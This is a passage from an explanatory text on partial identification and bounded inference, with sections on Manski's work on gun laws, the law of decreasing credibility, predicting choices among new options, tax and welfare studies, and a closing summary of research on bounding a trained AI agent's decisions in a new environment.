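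To judge whether variation of that size is realistic, Manski and Pepper looked at the years from 1970 to 1988, when neither state had such a law. They calculated how much each assumption would have had to bend in each year or pair of adjacent years, and took the largest value. The last column of this table applies those values to the murder rate in 1990:

| What stays the same without the law | Effect if exactly true | Largest violation, 1970–1988 | Effect if that much variation is possible |
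|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's murder rate over time | +1.06 | 2.0 | −0.94 to +3.06 |
| The rates of Virginia and Maryland | −2.74 | 2.7 | −5.44 to −0.04 |
| The change in the two states' rates | −0.86 | 2.3 | −3.16 to +1.44 |

Only the comparison between states still shows the direction of the effect, and raising its limit from 2.7 to 2.8 would bring zero back into the region. An assumption that held in the past may also fail later, since the states might have diverged more after 1988 than they ever had before. Manski and Pepper therefore treat these limits as a starting point. They report no confidence intervals, because they have the crime rates of whole states and see no sensible way to treat actual American history as a random sample of possible histories.

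Imposing two limits at once can narrow the region sharply. If Virginia's rate without the law was within 2.0 of its own 1988 rate and within 2.7 of Maryland's 1990 rate, it was between 8.85 and 9.75. The law then prevented between 0.04 and 0.94 murders per 100,000. But the two limits must add up to at least 3.80, the difference between Maryland's 11.55 and Virginia's 7.75, or no rate can satisfy both. The data therefore rule out assuming both that Virginia hardly changed and that it was very similar to Maryland, although they cannot rule out either assumption alone.

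Burglary in 2005 is a harder case. Before 1989, Virginia's burglary rate never changed by more than 206 per 100,000 from one year to the next. If the rate without the law had stayed within 206 of its 1988 level of 813, it would have been at least 607 in 2005. The actual rate was 395, so the law would have prevented at least 212 burglaries per 100,000. But Maryland's rate fell from 1,175 to 644 over the same period without such a law. Allowing for that decline, bounded difference-in-differences puts the effect in Virginia between −24 and +248. The two results don't overlap, so at least one of the limits is too strict. Manski and Pepper suspect the first, because a limit based on single-year changes is hard to defend over 17 years.

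They also tried a set of intermediate assumptions for 1990 to 2006. These included a tighter limit on difference-in-differences, which three quarters of the earlier pairs of years had met. They also assumed that without the law, Virginia would have had no more crime than Maryland, and that its crime rates would have been at or above their 1988 level until 1996 and at or below it from 1999 on. Under these assumptions, the law reduced murder and larceny in nearly every year and increased assaults after 1997. The effects on other crimes were generally negative in the 1990s and either positive or unclear in the 2000s.

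These results conflict with the standard assumption in earlier studies that the law has the same effect every year. If it did, the year could serve as an instrumental variable, and the true effect would lie in the overlap of all the yearly regions. For robbery there is no overlap, because the bounds for one year imply that the law added at least 23.2 robberies per 100,000, while the bounds for another imply that it prevented at least 78.2. The same conflict appears for every crime except murder. Either the effect changes over time or one of the intermediate assumptions is false. A changing effect might help explain why earlier estimates depended so much on which years researchers included.

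Researchers still publish single estimates. In *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime*, Donohue, Aneja and Weber report that the laws raised violent crime by 9%. They estimate an increase of about 14% over the first decade with a method that compares each state that adopted a law with a weighted combination of other states. If the combination closely tracked the state's crime rate for many years before the law, it is a better guide than Maryland alone. But the method still assumes that the combination would have kept tracking the state's crime rate if the law had not been adopted. A breakdown point for the 14% estimate would show how far that assumption could fail before the conclusion no longer held.

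Bounded variation helps much less in states that never adopted a right-to-carry law. Maryland had none during the study, so its own history contains no information about how much crime it would have had with one. Manski and Pepper could use only Virginia's crime rate after 1989 and an assumption about how similar the two states are. Most of the resulting bounds were too wide to show the direction of the effect. If no state had ever passed such a law, they would have had no observed crime rate under one to apply the assumption to.

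## The law of decreasing credibility

Each assumption that narrowed a region in Utah or Virginia was also one that a sceptic could doubt. Manski describes this trade-off in his 2003 book and calls it the law of decreasing credibility. According to the law, an inference becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it gain in strength.

The *strength* of an assumption is how much it rules out. Assumption A is stronger than B if A implies B but B does not imply A. In the tram survey, "silent residents differ from respondents by at most 10 points" is stronger than "they differ by at most 30 points". *Inference* is the step from data and assumptions to a conclusion, such as a region of 28% to 32%. The law compares inferences from the same data. Better data can make a strong assumption more credible, as random assignment does in a well-run experiment.

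*Credibility* is harder to define. Manski treats it as subjective and a matter of degree, and in 2026 he conceded that the concept "may defy deep definition". The *Oxford English Dictionary*, which he had consulted, defines "credibility" in terms of "credible", "credible" as "believable", and "believable" as "credible". He suggests that a prediction is credible if it rests on well-supported assumptions and sufficient data, but calls this answer superficial because it leaves "well-supported" and "sufficient" undefined.

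The law makes more sense as a claim about how much belief a conclusion deserves, which can be tested with probability theory, than as a claim about how much people actually believe it. As a claim about actual belief, the law would often be false, because people tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even when the details only add ways for it to be wrong.

### The law as a claim about probability

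Suppose that A implies B. Then B is true whenever A is true, and perhaps in other cases as well:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

A therefore cannot be more probable than B. The same reasoning applies to identification regions. A stronger assumption excludes every value that a weaker one excludes, and perhaps more, so its region lies inside the weaker assumption's region. The true value therefore cannot be more likely to fall in the smaller region than in the larger one.

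A planner might hold the following beliefs about the tram survey, if she takes for granted that the sample is representative and the answers are correct:

| Largest difference between silent residents and respondents | Share of the city that would use the tram | Planner's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Close to 0 |
| 10 points | 28% to 32% | 60% |
| 30 points | 24% to 36% | 90% |
| No limit | 24% to 44% | 100% |

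The first probability is close to zero because she has no reason to expect the two groups to match exactly. A pollster who assumes that answers are missing at random would probably say he only means that the groups are roughly alike. But that is a bounded-variation assumption without a stated bound, so his conclusion should be a range around 30%.

### Limits of the law

The inequality is weak, so an extra assumption sometimes leaves credibility unchanged. The city lost no credibility by assuming that the two interviewers' halves of the sample had the same opinions, because it had made the random split itself. Strictly, the law should say that credibility "does not increase" with the strength of the assumptions. The law also does not specify how steeply credibility will fall. When the planner tightened the limit from 30 points to 10, the probability the planner gave the assumption fell by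 30 percentage points, but for a colleague who knows the silent residents better it might fall by only two.

The law also does not rank assumptions when neither implies the other. The two opposite monotonicity assumptions about the tram gave regions of 30% to 44% and 24% to 30%. The second region is less than half as wide, but someone who believes that people ignored the survey because trams bored them will reasonably find the assumption behind it more probable.

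In a more extreme case from physics, the conservation of energy rules out countless conceivable machines, whereas the claim that Utah's judges send the riskiest offenders to residential treatment rules out very little. Most people would still rather bet on the conservation of energy, because many experiments could have contradicted it and none has. This is compatible with the law of decreasing credibility, which implies only that the claim that energy is conserved everywhere cannot be more credible than the claim that it is conserved in steam engines.

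A conclusion can also deserve more belief than the assumption used to reach it. For example, under the assumption of outcome optimisation, the effect of residential treatment in Utah lies between −2.5 and +36.5 points. The true effect might be +10, which is within that range, even if the judges never considered reoffending. If the data are sound, the probability that the true value lies in the range is at least as high as the probability that the assumption holds, and may be much higher. Doubt about an assumption therefore does not make the conclusion equally doubtful.

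The philosopher Nelson Goodman published the best-known puzzle about rival assumptions in 1955. An object is *grue* if it is green and first examined before the year 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the data equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined in 2100 or later. The law implies that "either all emeralds are green or all are grue" is at least as credible as each claim on its own, but it gives no reason to prefer "all emeralds are green."

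Manski answers that a scientist who understands the physics of colour and assumes that physical properties are stable over time can reasonably find the green prediction credible and the grue prediction not credible. That is surely right, but the assumption of stability is itself a claim about unexamined cases, and someone could insist that grue is the stable property. The preference for green comes from background knowledge, which an analyst must have before she can apply the law.

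### Incredible certitude

Manski uses the term *incredible certitude* for exact conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) describes six practices that contribute to it.

*Conventional certitude* is a prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be. In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills before the US Congress would cost, predicted that health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion between 2010 and 2019. The office expressed no uncertainty about this figure in its 25-page letter, and most of the press reported it as fact. For the decade after 2019, the office gave only a "broad range", although its figure for the first decade was uncertain too.

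Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, replied that the reform would raise deficits by $562 billion, also without giving a range. Manski calls such a dispute *dueling certitudes*. The figures were $700 billion apart, but both sides could have reasoned correctly, because they started from different assumptions.

*Conflating science and advocacy* means choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion fixed in advance. Manski's example is Milton Friedman's 1955 case for school vouchers. Friedman cited no evidence on how school finance affects education and put the burden of proof on defenders of public schools. *Illogical certitude* results from faulty reasoning, for example when a researcher fails to reject a hypothesis and announces that it is true. *Media overreach* is premature or exaggerated reporting of research.

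*Wishful extrapolation* is the use of untenable assumptions to extend a finding to new circumstances. Most often, the analyst assumes that the new situation matches the observed one in some respect, which Manski calls an invariance assumption. His main example is drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency requires randomised trials large enough to limit sampling error. But trial participants are volunteers, who may join for the payment, the free treatment or the chance to try a new drug, and they may respond differently from other patients. During a trial, neither patients nor doctors normally know who is getting which drug, whereas in ordinary practice they know and can react. The longest trials typically last only two or three years, so the FDA may approve a heart drug because it lowers cholesterol, before anyone knows whether it prevents heart attacks.

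To predict how well the drug will work in practice, the agency has to assume that these differences hardly matter. Vaccines add a further difficulty, because a small trial can measure how well a vaccine protects the people who receive it but not how much vaccinating half the country would slow the spread of the disease.

Extrapolation is wishful only when the assumption behind it lacks support. An invariance assumption can be weakened. For example, "the drug works equally well in practice" implies "the drug works nearly as well in practice", which is more credible and may be enough to justify approval. The AI developer's answer of "2%" also relied on an invariance assumption.

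### Are wide bounds useless?

Manski recalls that when he presented his first bounds at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Manski also repeats a story, which he thinks may be apocryphal, in which an economist gives President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replies that ranges are for cattle.

This seems too pessimistic as a claim about what clients can understand. Manski cites a large body of survey research in which most people gave sensible probabilities. He also notes that the British government requires its departments to give upper and lower bounds, as well as a central estimate, for the costs and benefits of the legislation they propose.

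The more serious complaint is that a client may understand a range and still have no use for it. Judges in Utah could do little with a finding that residential treatment might lower reoffending by as much as 55 percentage points or raise it by as much as 45. Manski replies that researchers should report a range under the weakest assumptions and then under successively stronger ones, as he and Nagin did. A reader who knows how Utah's judges assign offenders to treatment can use the range whose assumptions she believes. Readers who disagree about the effect of treatment can see that they disagree about how judges make those assignments, which they could not see from a single estimate.

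Philosophers have a different objection. Kyle Stanford, whom Manski quotes, reports that most thinkers see no reason to believe as little as possible when the evidence entitles them to believe more. This objection has some force. The tram planner is 90% sure that the share lies between 24% and 36%, and if she reports only the worst-case range of 24% to 44%, she withholds something useful. But she can report both ranges, because the law implies only that the narrower one is less certain and doesn't require her to assume as little as possible.

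### Local treatment effects

Some researchers avoid wide bounds by studying a narrower quantity that they can estimate credibly. In 1990 the economist Joshua Angrist studied how military service in the Vietnam era affected men's later earnings. Veterans differ from other men in many ways, so a direct comparison would be misleading. But the US government chose whom to draft by lottery, and some men, whom economists call *compliers*, served only because of their lottery number. Others would have volunteered whatever their number, and some would never have served, for example because of poor health.

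Guido Imbens and Angrist showed in 1994 how to point-identify the average effect among compliers, which they called the *local average treatment effect*, or LATE. For the draft, their method requires that the lottery was random, that a man's number affected his earnings only through military service, and that no man who would have volunteered stayed out because his number came up. The average effect for all men remains unidentified, because the data don't show how service would have affected those who would never serve.

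Manski objects that researchers who do this have changed the question and "sacrifice relevance for certitude". Nobody can list the compliers, because no record shows what a man would have done with a different number. The economist Angus Deaton made a similar criticism in a passage that Imbens quotes, comparing such researchers to people who control a light, let it fall where it may, and then claim that whatever it shows is what they were looking for.

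Imbens (2009), in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, has no quarrel with reporting bounds for the whole population. He wants researchers to report the local effect as well, because two studies can have identical bounds and opposite local effects. His example is a drug trial in which half the patients take the drug if offered it and half refuse. (The survival rates in a footnote to his working paper do not produce the results he states, but the ones below do.)

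Suppose nobody in the control group can get the drug, and 37.5% of that group survive. In the group that is offered the drug, half take it, and 25% of those who take it survive. If everyone took the drug, the survival rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%, because nobody knows how many of the refusers would survive if they took it. The average effect of the drug is therefore between −25 and +25 percentage points.

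Suppose that 37.5% of the refusers survive. Refusers make up half the control group too, so the other half, the compliers, must have a 37.5% survival rate without the drug. The drug lowers their rate by 12.5 percentage points, to 25%. But if 62.5% of the refusers survive, only 12.5% of the compliers can survive without the drug, and it raises their rate by 12.5 points. The bounds on the effect for the whole population are −25 to +25 points in both cases. Imbens argues that a decision-maker would be considerably less likely to adopt the drug for everyone in the first case, so reporting only the bounds omits relevant information.

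The relevance of the local effect depends on the decision. If a health service plans to offer the drug and let patients refuse, as in the trial, the offer changes overall survival by half the local effect, a loss or gain of 6.25 points, and the trial identifies this change exactly. If the service plans to give the drug to everyone, half of its patients will be people whose response nobody has observed. The local effect can then narrow the bounds only with an assumption about how similar refusers are to compliers. Imbens makes the same distinction for the draft. Compliers are the right group for deciding how to compensate men whom the draft forced to serve, but a future draft might take nearly everyone.

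The law of decreasing credibility compares answers to a single question, and a LATE study answers a different one, so the law can't settle this dispute. Imbens's proposal to report both quantities seems right. Manski's criticism applies to studies that report only the local effect and let readers mistake it for the effect on everybody.

### Occam's razor

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The philosopher Richard Swinburne argued in 1997 that, other things being equal, the simplest hypothesis is more likely to be true than any other. The law does not refute him, because a simple hypothesis usually contradicts its complicated rivals and so is neither stronger nor weaker than they are. If he is right, analysts could often exclude much of a wide region on grounds of simplicity.

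Manski replies that "simplicity" is vague and that he knows of no serious reason to think simple hypotheses are more often true. Dominitz and Manski add that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature and society, where particles form galaxies and individuals form nations. Manski also asks why a scientist has to choose one hypothesis when she could report what each plausible one predicts.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) sets out a more precise argument for simplicity from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program can learn from examples. Suppose a program has to predict from people's ages whether they will use the tram, and can use only rules of the form "everyone below a certain age will". These rules can classify any one resident either way, but they cannot classify two residents so that only the older one rides. Rules of the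 form "everyone between two ages will" can classify two residents in every possible way, but not three, because they cannot include the youngest and the oldest without the one in the middle. The largest number of cases that a class of rules can classify in every possible way is its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is 1 for the first class and 2 for the second.

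A class with a low VC dimension can fit fewer patterns, so a program that uses it is less likely to mistake chance for a pattern. Suppose the program picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on its examples. It should have an error rate within ε of the best rule in the class, with a probability of at least 1 − q. The number of examples that guarantees this is roughly proportional to

(d − log q)/ε²

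where d is the VC dimension. A simpler class therefore needs fewer examples. The guarantee holds for any process that generates the cases, provided that it generates the examples and the new cases independently and in the same way.

This is a good argument for simple classes of rules, but it does not support Swinburne's claim about single hypotheses. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who made an early version of the argument in 1978, pointed out that a class of complicated rules would do just as well if it were equally small. A single hypothesis also has no fixed degree of simplicity, because, as Sterkenburg notes, one can always design a language that makes a simple hypothesis complex. For example, someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

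The guarantee is also only relative to the best rule in the class. If residents' ages are unrelated to whether they use the tram, all the rules will be bad, and the program will find one of the least bad. Sterkenburg accepts this limit and argues that people should choose the class based on what they already know, and prefer a simple one only as far as that knowledge permits.

The law of decreasing credibility applies to the choice of a class of prediction rules. The claim that a small class contains a rule that predicts well is stronger than the same claim about a larger class that includes it, so it cannot be more credible. A smaller class reduces the risk of fitting noise but increases the risk that none of its rules predicts well.

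The argument from learning theory does not help with identification either. With unlimited examples, the program would find the best rule in either class, and the simpler class would lose its advantage. It would still have to choose between hypotheses that agree on everything the data could show and disagree elsewhere, like "green" and "grue", and a guarantee about new cases from the same source cannot help with that choice. Manski and Sterkenburg therefore disagree less than their positions on Occam's razor might suggest. Manski quotes Sterkenburg's statement that his argument does not assume the true hypothesis is simple.

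### Choosing what to assume

The law is most useful for ordering nested assumptions from weak to strong. Tamer calls the resulting list of regions a menu of estimates and relates it to the psychologist Clyde Coombs's principle of buying information with assumptions. He also cites Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl, who warned in 1950 that researchers should base a model on prior knowledge, and possibly on simplicity, but not on the wish to identify the quantity that interests them.

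Choosing how strong an assumption to accept is a matter of judgement, and the choice can depend on the stakes. The tram planner might accept a 10% risk of being wrong and use the range of 24% to 36% to plan the first year's timetable, but insist on 24% to 44% before signing a thirty-year contract. She would have to learn more about the silent residents to find out whether her 90% was reasonable.

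An analyst can adopt a non-refutable assumption and announce that he will keep it until someone proves it wrong, even though the available data cannot refute it. Manski finds nothing illogical in that, but other people can ask what supports the assumption and give the analyst's conclusions little weight if he has no answer.

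## Predicting choices among options never offered

The Utah records were consistent with any result from 0% to 100% for a wilderness camp, because no judge had ever sent anyone there. When the unknown outcome is itself a choice, an analyst can also use people's preferences, which may stay the same when the options change. Molinari recounts that Paul Samuelson began in 1938 to work out what a person's choices imply about their preferences, an approach called revealed preference, and that later economists used it to predict choices in new situations.

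In *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, Manski (2007) applies this reasoning to populations whose members have different tastes. A *counterfactual choice probability* is the share of people who would choose an option from a menu they have not faced. Manski uses the choices people have made to bound the share of people with each pattern of tastes, then calculates what those bounds imply for the new menu.

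### Types of chooser

In the simplest version, a person's *type* is a ranking, without ties, of all the options, including the new one. The person picks the highest-ranked option on any menu they are offered.

Suppose a railway runs two trains between the same cities. Train a costs $40 and takes four hours, and train b costs $60 and takes three. 80% of passengers choose a. The railway is thinking of adding a third train, c, and wants to know how many people would take it. Three trains allow six rankings:

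| Ranking, best to worst | Choice from {a, b} | Choice from {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | a |
| a, c, b | a | a |
| c, a, b | a | c |
| b, a, c | b | b |
| b, c, a | b | b |
| c, b, a | b | c |

Ticket sales show that 80% of passengers belong to the three types who prefer a to b and 20% to the other three, but not how either group divides among its types. Train c's share could therefore range from zero, if nobody ranks it first, to 100%, if everybody does. Train a can keep at most 80% of passengers and train b at most 20%, and either could lose all its passengers to c. The three shares must also add up to 100%, so if c attracts half the passengers, b can have at most 20% and a must have between 30% and 50%.

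The same calculation works for any number of options. If πₖ is the share of people who have ranking k, then

share choosing x from a menu = sum of πₖ over all rankings that put x highest on that menu

Each observed share gives one such equation. The analyst finds the values of πₖ that satisfy all the equations and make the share on the new menu as large or as small as possible. Computers can do this quickly by linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints.

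The limits of 80% and 20% depend on the assumption that preferences are stable, so that adding c does not change how anyone ranks a and b. That could be false if, for example, c were much worse than a but cost nearly as much, because a might then look like a bargain and attract some of b's passengers. If a's share rose to 85%, the railway would know that at least one of its assumptions was wrong.

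The assumption that rules out ties also matters. Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, points out that rationality implies nothing about how a person chooses between equally good options. If any number of passengers might be indifferent between all the trains, 80% choosing a today would not rule out 100% choosing b tomorrow.

Choices from a new menu can be hard to predict even when every option on it has been offered before. Suppose the railway had run each pair of the three trains on different days, never all three together, and passengers had split evenly between the two trains each day. Perhaps half the passengers rank the trains a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Nobody would then choose b if all three ran. But the records would look the same if half the passengers put b first, half put it last, and each half were evenly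 divided over whether they preferred a or c, and then b would get 50%. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, found that choices from varying menus only partially identify how common each ranking is, even if people always prefer more of a good characteristic. For consumer demand, Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, derived tight bounds on choices in new situations without restricting how tastes differ from person to person.

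### Connecting a new option to old ones

Stable rankings don't restrict the share of passengers who would choose c, because each passenger could rank c anywhere. To narrow the range, the railway has to assume something that relates c to the other trains.

Manski's 2007 paper considers the assumption that utility is linear in attributes. Each passenger gives one weight to a dollar of the fare and another to an hour of travel, multiplies each attribute by its weight, and chooses the train with the highest total. The weights can differ between passengers in any way. What this implies about c depends on its attributes:

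- If c costs $50 and takes three and a half hours, it lies halfway between a and b. Every passenger's total for c is then the average of the totals for a and b, so nobody strictly prefers it to both.
- If c costs $20 and takes five hours, it lies beyond a on the same line. Switching from a to c saves $20 and adds an hour, exactly like switching from b to a. The 80% who find that exchange worthwhile will make it twice and choose c. The other 20% will stay with b, and a will have no passengers.
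- If c costs $40, takes four hours and has beds, it has an attribute that never varied in the data. Neither a nor b has beds, so past choices contain no information about how much passengers care about them. The range for c is again 0% to 100%.

*Partial Identification in Nonseparable Binary Response Models with Endogenous Regressors* (Gu and Russell, 2021) explains that, in a related class of models, assumptions of this sort work by giving certain types a probability of zero. With c halfway between a and b, linear utility leaves only two of the six rankings, (a, c, b) and (b, c, a). With c beyond a, it leaves (c, a, b) and (b, a, c). When c has beds, all six rankings are possible. If the railway also assumes that everyone likes having a bed, nobody can rank a above c. Everyone who used to choose a will then switch to c, and c's share will be between 80% and 100%.

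Rationality alone therefore restricts choices among familiar options, but a prediction about a new option depends on assumptions about how it relates to the familiar ones. The AI developer's scripted offers also never varied in whether they were real, since none of them was.

Linear utility gives an exact prediction for a train that has never run, but it is a strong assumption, and weakening it slightly loses nearly all of that precision. It implies that a fifth hour on the train bothers each passenger exactly as much as the fourth. The railway could instead assume only that each extra minute is at least as tiresome as the one before, while still treating every dollar alike. The 20% who pay $20 to avoid a fourth hour would then pay at least as much to avoid a fifth, so they will not take the five-hour train. The other 80% may also find five hours too long, so the prediction for that train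 changes from exactly 80% to anything from 0% to 80%. For the halfway train, the prediction changes from zero to anything from 0% to 100%, because the first extra half-hour might hardly bother people and the second might bother them a lot.

More varied menus can narrow the range of possible shares. Suppose utility is linear after all, and passengers dislike both paying and travelling. The choice between a and b then shows that 80% of them value an hour at less than $20. If the railway offered the five-hour train for $10, it would save $50 compared with b and take two hours longer, so everyone who values an hour at less than $25 would take it. That group includes at least the 80% who value an hour at less than $20. Now suppose that on another route 95% of passengers refused to pay $30 to save an hour. If tastes are the same on both routes, between 80% and 95% of passengers would take the $10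 train.

Economists still study new products this way. *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf, 2026) returns to the "pure characteristics" model, in which people value a product only for its attributes.

### Predicting the effects of a new income tax

When a government changes its income tax, everyone faces new combinations of income and leisure. Economic theory does not predict whether people will work more or less when taxes rise. They have a reason to work less, because each hour earns less, but also a reason to work more, because they are poorer. Manski notes that most recent studies find that higher taxes reduce work, whereas the opposite view prevailed in the early twentieth century. He suspects that the modern consensus may come from the researchers' models. These usually assume that hours of work move in only one direction as take-home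 pay rises, and that everyone in a broad demographic group responds in the same way.

His paper begins by assuming only that people prefer more income and more leisure. Suppose the current tax is 15% on the first $50,000 and 25% on the rest, and the government proposes a flat 20%. The two taxes take the same amount from someone who earns $100,000. The flat tax takes less from people who earn more than that, and more from people who earn less.

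Suppose a woman could earn $150,000 working full time, but works 80% of full time and earns $120,000. The flat tax would leave her $1,000 better off at her present hours. It would leave her worse off if she worked less than two thirds of full time, and she already rejected those hours when they paid more after tax, so she will not choose them now. She might still reduce her work to 70% or increase it to 100%. If she worked half time today, revealed preference would not predict her hours at all. Nor would it predict the hours of anyone whose full-time wage is below $100,000.

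To find out how much further assumptions would help, Manski constructed a population whose preferences he knew. Wages ran from $50,000 to $400,000, roughly as among American men in 2011, and people could work full time, three quarters, half or not at all. The current tax was 20% up to $100,000 and 30% above, and the proposal was a flat 25%. Tax revenue was $7,652 per person under the current system and would have been $9,211 under the flat tax. He then calculated what an analyst could have predicted about the second figure. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions in the rows above it:

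| Assumption | Predicted revenue per person |
|---|---|
| None, and no data on hours worked | $0 to $18,969 |
| People prefer more income and more leisure | $593 to $18,969 |
| Tastes have the same distribution at every wage up to $200,000, and at every wage above it | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Everyone's preferences follow the CES formula | $6,883 to $10,444 |
| Within each wage group, everyone is equally willing to trade income for leisure | No value fits |

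Data on hours, together with the assumption that more is better, raised the lower end by only $593. Assuming that people with different wages have the same mix of tastes had a much larger effect. These people face different menus, so under this assumption the choices of people on $100,000 contain information about what people on $150,000 would do. The computation was also much harder. Each wage group faced 24 combinations of income and leisure, which can be ranked in about 6.2 × 10²³ ways. Assuming that more is better reduced this to 7,654 rankings in the lower group and 4,000 in the higher one.

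The assumption of equal tastes is easy to doubt, since people who care a lot about money may train for better-paid jobs. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, a standard one, has two numbers for each person, the weight on income relative to leisure and how easily one can make up for the other. The last assumption in the table gave everyone in a wage group the same second number. It was false, because Manski had given people five different values, and the data contradicted it among high earners.

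Even the range of $6,883 to $10,444 includes the current revenue of $7,652, so the analyst could not have told the government whether the flat tax would raise or lower revenue. The range was certain to contain the true figure only because Manski had built the population to satisfy the assumptions behind the range. An analyst of a real population would not know whether anyone's preferences followed the CES formula. Manski complains that researchers regularly make such assumptions only for convenience.

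### A welfare experiment in Connecticut

Kline and Tartari (2015), in *Bounding the Labor Supply Responses to a Randomized Welfare Experiment*, applied revealed preference to a real reform. Between January 1996 and February 1997, researchers randomly assigned 4,803 Connecticut women who received or had applied for welfare to either the existing programme or a new one, Jobs First. Kline and Tartari used data on 4,642 of them for the seven quarters after assignment.

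The old programme reduced a woman's grant as her earnings rose. Jobs First let her keep all of it until her earnings passed the federal poverty line, and withdrew it completely above that. It also enforced stricter requirements to look for work. In 1997 a mother of two could receive $543 a month, and her poverty line was $1,111. If she earned $1,200 without welfare, she could cut her earnings to $1,100, claim the grant and have $1,643. Earlier research had found almost no effect on average earnings, but this could be because some women started work and others cut back, and the two changes offset each other.

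Nobody could observe the same woman under both programmes, so Kline and Tartari asked which changes in behaviour would make sense. They distinguished seven situations, with 42 possible moves between them, according to whether a woman earned nothing, something up to the poverty line or more than that, whether she received welfare, and whether she reported her earnings honestly. Jobs First made working on welfare and reporting earnings below the line at least as attractive as before. It made being on welfare without work no more attractive, and in their model it did not affect the value of the other five situations. A woman whose old choice had not become worse would therefore either keep it or move to the one that had improved. Women on Jobs First also had nothing to gain by hiding earnings below the line. Together, these restrictions left only 10 of the 42 moves.

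Women who would have been off welfare and earning more than the poverty line could either stay off welfare and keep earning that much, or reduce their earnings and claim the grant. Being off welfare with earnings above the poverty line was 28% less common in the Jobs First group, so at least 28% of these women must have cut their earnings. The true share could be higher, because other women may have moved into that situation and offset part of the decline. Allowing for sampling error lowers the minimum to 20%, and the upper limit remains 100%.

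The model also implies that nobody who would have worked under the old programme stopped because of Jobs First. The share of women who started working, among those who would not have worked, is therefore point-identified. It was between 14% and 20%, a range due only to sampling error. At least 2% of women who would have been on welfare without a job instead took one and hid some of their earnings to keep the grant.

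These conclusions are open to dispute. *Behavioral responses and welfare reform* (2018), based on data from the same experiment, found no evidence that women worked less in order to qualify for welfare. Kline and Tartari's estimates satisfied all sixteen testable inequalities implied by their model, but the model could still be wrong. For example, it assumes that the reform did not change which jobs a woman could get. Jobs First pushed people to find work quickly, while the old programme's services, which reached few recipients, emphasised education. If some women rushed into poorly paid jobs and missed better ones, fewer would earn above the poverty line even if none had cut her earnings to get the grant.

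The experiment had offered both programmes, so Kline and Tartari were working out who had changed their behaviour rather than predicting choices among options never offered. With data from the old programme alone, their model would have implied that Jobs First would not reduce the share of women in work. It would have allowed the share of the higher earners who would cut their earnings to be anything from none to all.

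### Asking people in advance

Manski doubts that better theory will reveal much more about people's preferences for income and leisure, and would rather collect better data. Governments could randomly assign people to different tax schedules, as the United States did in the negative income tax experiments of the 1970s. Researchers could also follow the same people as their wages and taxes change. However, a person's choices in different years may not be independent, because someone who plans ahead may work long hours one year to rest the next.

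A cheaper method is to describe several situations and ask people what they would choose in each. The railway could ask passengers about a sleeper train before buying one. Manski recommends such questions but cautions that interpreting the answers requires assumptions about how people understand the scenario and how they decide on a reply. Suppose 60% of passengers say they would take the sleeper. If the railway assumes that at most 10% of passengers would act differently from their answer, it can conclude that between 50% and 70% would take it. If it assumes nothing about how answers relate to behaviour, the range is still 0% to 100%.

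## Bounding a trained agent's choices in a new environment

The railway could assume that its passengers knew what a four-hour journey involves. But an AI system in an unfamiliar environment acts on what it expects each action to do there, and the people who trained it may not know what it expects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind (2025), addresses this problem with the kind of worst-case bounds that Robins and Manski derived for treatments. Bellot and his colleagues suppose that an observer has unlimited data on what each decision led to in one environment, and ask which decisions by the agent she can rule out in another.

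### Causal models and grounding

A *causal model* is a set of equations that specify how each quantity in a system depends on the others and on hidden factors. The equations imply what would happen if someone changed one of the quantities, which can't be worked out from correlations alone. For example, a falling barometer often precedes rain, but a causal model of the weather implies that pushing the needle down by hand would not make it rain.

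Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI behaves as if it had its own causal model, called its *world model*, and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. Utility here is a score between 0 and 1 that the observer can also record, such as whether a patient recovers. A "belief" is any probability that follows from the world model. They claim only that some such model accounts for the AI's behaviour, and make no claim about what happens inside the system.

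So far, the world model could be wrong about everything. To connect it to the data, they assume *grounding*, which means that for each decision the AI could make, its model gives every observable result the same probability it has in the training environment. They suggest this might be reasonable for an AI that learned by reinforcement in that environment, where it could try things and see what followed. Grounding does not extend to any other environment.

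### Two world models that fit the same data

The main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure the clinic records as 0 or 1. A new drug will set everyone's reading to 1. Which treatment will the AI then prefer?

The patients belong to five equally common types, which the clinic cannot tell apart. The table lists the treatments on which each type recovers, in training and under two world models of what the new drug would do:

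| Type | Reading in training | Recovers in training on | With the new drug, first model | With the new drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B only | A only |

The two models match on everything observable in training. They also match on types 1 and 4, whose reading was already 1, so the new drug changes nothing for them. They differ on the other three types, because there are no data on how those patients do at a reading of 1. Under the first model, with the new drug, 80% would recover on B and 20% on A, so an AI with this model would choose B. Under the second, 40% would recover on B and 80% on A, so the AI would choose A.

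In the paper's example, the first model is also the true one. A clinical trial of the new drug would therefore show that B is better, but it would not show which treatment the AI prefers, because the AI has not seen the results and the second model fits its experience just as well. So an observer can know exactly how the new environment works and still not know what the AI believes about it.

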